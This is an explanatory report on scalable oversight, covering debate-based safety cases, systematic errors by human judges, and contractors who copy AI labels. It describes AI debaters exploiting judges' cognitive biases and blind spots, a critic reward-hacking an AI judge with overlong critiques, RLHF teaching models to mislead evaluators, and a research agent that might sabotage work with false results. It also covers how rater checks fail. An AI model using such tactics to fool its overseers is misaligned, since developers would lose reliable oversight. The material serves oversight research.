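A paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sets out what debate would require of human judges. The paper, by Buhl and colleagues, sketches a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company would train the agent through debate, using a model that imitates human judges to pick the winners.

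Buhl and colleagues assume that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model imitating them adds few of its own. Random errors, they write, "should wash out over the course of training". They do not assume that judges are independent or always right. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

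The type of error judges make matters as well as the rate. Suppose two groups of judges are each right 70% of the time overall. The first group is right 70% of the time on every question. The second is right 77% of the time on nine-tenths of questions but only 7% of the time on the remaining tenth, where a common intuition misleads them. With enough verdicts, the first group would push a model toward the right answer on every question, while the second would push it toward the wrong answer on a tenth of them, no matter how many more verdicts were collected.

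Debaters could make a blind spot more harmful by steering debates into it. If half of all debates in the example ended in the blind spot, the judges' accuracy would fall from 70% to 42%. Geoffrey Irving (2025), an AISI researcher, examines this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He starts by assuming that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. That share depends on which questions they get, and trained debaters may raise questions very unlike the ones people normally answer.

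Irving's partial remedy is to let the debater attacking a claim overturn a limited share of the judges' answers. The claim's defender can then win only with an argument that would hold even if that many of the answers were wrong. But the developer still has to decide how large the share should be and which questions to measure it on.

### Tricks that work on judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on whether debaters can exploit people's biases. AI systems debated who committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the culprit.

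The tricks moved verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues had kept only tricks that moved at least one AI judge toward that side and none away from it, so a typical trick may have less effect. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using the trick, and they were less likely than the others to favor it.

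Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, compared with 41% when it spoke second. The gap may overstate the effect of speaking order, because each story kept the same order throughout and the two stories in which the correct side spoke second may have been harder.

Only one side used a trick in each debate, so this experiment can't show whether tricks would cancel out if both sides learned them. Tricks did not cancel out in some early training runs at Google DeepMind that used an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. With no limit on length, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers.

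Once the researchers limited the length of critiques, debate worked better than training without a critic. The judge stayed accurate for longer, and the share of problems the model solved peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate. This partly supports the central reply, since a judge weaker than the trained model still gave useful verdicts. But the researchers could correct for the judge's preference for long critiques only after they noticed it, and human judges may have weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

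A model can learn to exploit human judges without anyone telling it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary RLHF made a model better at convincing people but no better at its tasks. Evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer. After RLHF, the rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks.

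### Why several judges need to be independent of each other

Using several judges might help if they make different mistakes. In the study by Carro and colleagues, small groups of people read a debate and then voted, with confident judges' votes counting more. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the question after the debate, the discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

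How much a panel helps depends on whether its members' errors are correlated. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K

Here ε is each judge's error rate, K is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, the variance is inversely proportional to K. When ρ is 0.5, seven judges reduce it only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and a hundred reduce it slightly less than two would. In the study, the best panel of three AI judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes.

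Human judges who read the same AI critique may also come to share its mistakes. If they all adopt it, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 1, and a panel of seven tells the developer no more than a single judge would. Panels improve accuracy only if their members' errors are at least partly independent, so they need independence even if accuracy is all that oversight needs. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk proposing juries for debates, Voudouris warns that combining jurors' verdicts can amplify the error when they share a bias.

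Repeated checks by one person have the same limitation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time. It survives five rounds at most 0.24% of the time if the rounds fail independently. But if the person misunderstands the check in the same way every time, further rounds won't remove that 10% risk.

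### Judging answers that nobody knows

The researchers in these experiments could measure accuracy because they already had the answers, which a developer using scalable oversight on a new research problem would not have. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to their mathematics problems only to measure progress. In training without debate, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so a developer who could see only the reward would have thought that training was going well.

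Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where developers can compare human verdicts with the correct answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases in judges' verdicts, but they would miss biases that nobody has identified. Developers could also plant errors in the work that judges review, but only errors they already know how to recognise.

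In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the human error rate on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving a sample of questions to teams with more expertise and time. This resembles the blind second decision described earlier. It works as long as extra effort gets people closer to the truth, but it can't reveal a mistake that the experts also make.

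Judges' confidence is another clue to whether they are right, but an unreliable one. In the human debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. They were that confident in fewer than a third of their verdicts. Recchia's participants, by contrast, grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them.

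Accuracy is a poor substitute for independence when there is no answer key. A judge who copies a model that is 95% accurate on test questions will also score 95%, but will score only 60% on harder questions if the model's accuracy falls to 60%. A judge who worked out the answers separately could disagree with the model more often on the harder questions, which would give the same warning as physicians' first entries. The developer could not tell from the test score alone which kind of judge it had hired.

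The difficulty is likely to grow as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games, including debate. For a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, debate succeeded most often, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen AI became stronger. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect AI-assisted safety research to contain undetected systematic errors, because much of it has no clear standard of success and people's judgment of it is systematically flawed.

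### Where a proof can replace the judge

In some subjects, developers can avoid relying on human verdicts. Proof-checking software, for example, verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to find the argument persuasive or even understand it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Liu and colleagues cite this result as an example of AI's progress in mathematics, but add that judging scientific explanations and new hypotheses often takes more than checking a final answer.

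Even after software has checked a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and a result without that force would be a different theorem. Software can verify either proof but can't determine which theorem the reader wanted.

Many of the claims developers most need to check have no agreed formal statement. For example, nobody has written "this safety report is not misleading" or "this refusal gives the supporting letter proper weight" as a theorem.

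## Checking the people whose ratings train and evaluate AI

Where no proof is available, developers still depend on people's verdicts, many of which come from contractors. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers to real users. Other contractors, like those in *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, write sample prompts, ideal answers and checklists of what a good answer needs. Any of them could submit a chatbot's work as their own, and the developer would then get another AI system's opinion instead of the human judgment it paid for.

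### What the usual controls catch

Labelling firms can mix in questions whose answers they already know. These expose people who have misunderstood the instructions and people who click at random, since someone guessing between two options gets ten in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts. But a chatbot can answer most such questions, so someone who copies its answers will usually pass.

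Firms can also give several raters the same item and measure how often they agree. If honest raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, two of them will agree on 68% of items, while someone choosing at random will agree with them on only 50%. One contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. Low agreement could expose that person, but it would count against a rater who was right when everyone else was wrong.

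Time records catch people who rush. According to Cox, reviewers on OpenAI projects look out for contractors who finish very quickly. But copying from a chatbot isn't always quick. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of online surveys, found that people who appeared to be using AI took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but a minimum time would not have stopped the apparent AI users.

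Some firms also record workers' screens. In an article reposted by a forum user, Infrapink, a worker called Bob describes searching screenshots for signs of AI use at the training platform Outlier, where software called Hubstaff took them at random intervals. A source at Scale AI, which owns Outlier, says in The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that Hubstaff was used to pay people correctly, not to "actively monitor" them. Screenshots can show a chatbot open on the work computer but not one on a phone, and they don't establish who is at the keyboard. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups where people buy and sell data workers' accounts, so the person a firm vetted may not be the one doing the rating.

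Many projects ban AI. Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors for OpenAI work, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. A ban may deter some people, but the firm still has to detect those who use AI anyway. One document Cox obtained tells reviewers to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue" and forbids them to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. The best current detectors are more reliable than that suggests, at least for ordinary English prose. But they can't check a rater who only clicks on the better of two answers, because the rater hasn't written anything.

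### How many raters use AI

The first well-known estimate came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate that 33–46% of the workers used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the rate for other tasks could have been lower.

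Xu and Malkin's surveys, from July and August 2025, asked people about drones and privacy. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted text at least as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. On the standard survey, they flagged 84% of 49 participants on MTurk and 8% of 50 on Prolific, a rival platform popular with academics. They had no independent confirmation of who used AI. On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few organised groups may account for much of the 84%.

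Asking participants whether they had used AI was of little use on Prolific, where all 150 denied it, including the five who were flagged across three versions of the survey. On MTurk, 39% said they had, but some of them may have been clicking at random.

Of the flagged participants, 67% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although leading chatbots could answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest, in which case the question would detect carelessness but not AI use.

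Blocking copy and paste on MTurk didn't ensure that participants thought about the questions themselves. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a more reassuring result from a study funded by Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. It used Prolific's own detection tool, which had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the study, objected that outsiders can't test the tool and that Prolific has a financial stake in the result.

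The two studies also looked for different things. Prolific's tool passed a test on surveys that AI had completed from start to finish. That test doesn't establish how often the tool would catch a person who answers some questions and pastes in a chatbot's text for others, which a rater is more likely to do. The low figure is therefore reassuring mainly about fully automated responses.

For professional raters, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One contractor told Cox that people on OpenAI projects use AI "all the time" and that "tons" have been caught. Another, who had lost their job for using it, said they had "just needed a little boost". *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian news report, describes a *New Scientist* investigation that found many people paid to train advanced models were using chatbots to do the work. In the article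 Infrapink reposted, a worker called Alice says that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. These accounts show that some raters use AI and that firms miss some of it, but they don't show how common it is.

### Showing raters the AI's label first

Some projects openly give raters an AI system's labels to check, which lets researchers measure how much the raters copy them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from discussions of COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, and participants chose from 20 labels for themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. Some participants worked without AI labels, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a written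 list or already highlighted on the screen.

When people worked alone, a majority of the five applied 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81–87% when they saw its suggestions. All five agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when working alone and with 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what someone would conclude from the conversations. People found four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data when they worked alone, and 19 when they had the suggestions. A health department relying on the labels made with suggestions might spend its money on publishing statistics that few residents had mentioned.

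The usual controls did not reveal the change. People failed 11.6% of the check questions, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. They took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they also felt more confident and agreed with each other more often.

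GPT-4 also appeared to perform much better when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, though its answers were the same in both cases.

These results don't show that the assisted labels were worse. The themes were open to interpretation, and people working alone often disagreed, so GPT-4 may have detected themes they missed. But we can't test that by scoring GPT-4 against labels it helped to choose.

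*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. Two people checked a model's emotion labels for short texts and agreed with the model and each other 70–80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. They then went back to showing the labels. With only two people checking, though, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

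### A model of copying

A simple model explains why copying can improve a rater's scores while making the ratings less useful. Suppose each item has two possible labels and an AI system is right with probability m. A rater copies the AI's label with probability c, and otherwise judges the item unaided with accuracy a. Then:

overall accuracy = cm + (1 − c)a

accuracy when the AI is wrong = (1 − c)a

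If a rater who is right 80% of the time unaided copies half their answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy rises to 85%. But their accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong falls from 80% to 40%.

| | No copying | Copying half the time | Always copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's overall accuracy | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| One rater's accuracy when the AI is wrong | 80% | 40% | 0% |
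| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 79% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy of a five-person majority | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Accuracy of that majority when the AI is wrong | 94% | 32% | 0% |

Suppose the firm tests this rater with 100 typical items whose answers it knows. The AI is right about 90 of them, and copying the AI raises the number the rater gets right among those from 72 to 81. Among the other ten, copying lowers the number from eight to four. The rater's total rises from 80 to 85, so a firm that pays bonuses for accuracy will reward the copying.

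Easy test questions make this worse. Schroeder and colleagues chose check questions on which nearly everyone had agreed, which is a sensible way to test whether people understand a task. But if the AI gets all such questions right and an independent rater gets 80% right, a rater who copies the AI half the time scores 90%, and one who always copies it scores 100%.

Known-answer questions reveal copying only if the AI gets some of them wrong. On 20 questions that the AI gets wrong, the independent rater should get about 16 right, and the rater who copies the AI half the time should get about eight right. With a pass mark of 13, about 3% of independent raters would fail and 2% of half-time copiers would pass. If the firm chose its questions at random, it would need about 200 to include 20 that the AI gets wrong.

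These questions are hard to find. The firm can collect cases where experts have corrected an AI system, but a contractor may secretly use a different system that gets those cases right. Questions that an AI gets wrong are also often hard for people, so a score of 50% might be respectable. The firm should therefore compare raters with trusted colleagues who answered the same questions under supervision and without AI.

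Copying from the same AI makes raters agree more often. In the model, two raters who each copy the AI half the time agree on 79% of items, even though they never discuss their answers. When the AI is wrong, they agree on the wrong label 36% of the time and on the right one only 16% of the time.

Copying the AI can also make each rater more accurate but their majority verdict less accurate. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right on 94% of items, because most of them seldom err on the same item. If each copies an AI that is right 90% of the time on half the items, each rater's accuracy rises to 85%, but the majority's falls to 92%. On items the AI gets wrong, the majority is right less often than a single rater who copies half the time. A firm that checks only each rater's accuracy would think that copying had improved its data.

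Raters who copy an AI system can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose a rival system is also right 90% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes. Both systems would score 85% against the majority verdicts of five independent raters. If the raters had copied the first system half the time, it would score 96% and its rival 84%. A developer relying on those scores would favor the system the raters had copied, even though the two are equally accurate.

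The model assumes that the rater does equally well on items the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If the same items are hard for both, the rater will correct even fewer of the AI's errors.

### When copying does harm

There is a good case for giving raters AI labels. They sometimes save time, although Schroeder and colleagues found no saving, and an AI system can notice things that tired people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which people labelled more than 10,000 texts for what each revealed about its speaker. An expert later reviewed texts with disputed labels. In the reviewed texts, the original annotators were nearly always right when they applied a label, but for many labels they had missed about half the texts that deserved it. For example, the AI spotted that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, which the annotators had overlooked.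 They probably missed a smaller share across the whole collection, since the review concentrated on disagreements.

Copying does little harm when a developer needs many labels that are right on average and mistakes have minor consequences. Someone sorting a million documents by topic for a search tool might reasonably prefer the half-time copier's labels, which are 85% accurate, to the independent rater's, which are 80% accurate. But the AI's own labels would be 90% accurate and cost much less, so the copying mostly wastes money.

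Copying the AI's answers does real damage when the ratings are supposed to correct the AI. If the AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 items and an independent rater corrects 80 of them, a rater who copies the AI half the time corrects only 40. The next version of the model then learns from labels that repeat 60 of those mistakes. Copying also harms safety reviews, where people look for failures the AI missed, and the answer keys developers use to measure a model's accuracy.

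Copying AI answers does the most harm when raters are asked what people want. Jain and colleagues point out that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences. If a rater asks a chatbot which of two replies is kinder, the developer gets a prediction of people's preferences instead of a person's actual preference. Even a good prediction can't reveal that people's preferences have changed.

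A developer can often get the benefits of both by collecting human and AI labels separately and then combining them, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls hybridisation. *WhoSaidIt* similarly used decide-first review. In the model, the independent rater and the AI would agree on 74% of items, and their shared label would be right 97% of the time. An expert could then decide the other 26%, which would include 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes.

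If the rater secretly copied the AI half the time, they would agree with it on 87% of items, and the expert would see only 40 of the mistakes. A firm that tried to catch copiers by looking for such unusually high agreement could dismiss its best people, because an honest rater who was right 95% of the time would agree with the AI on 86% of items.
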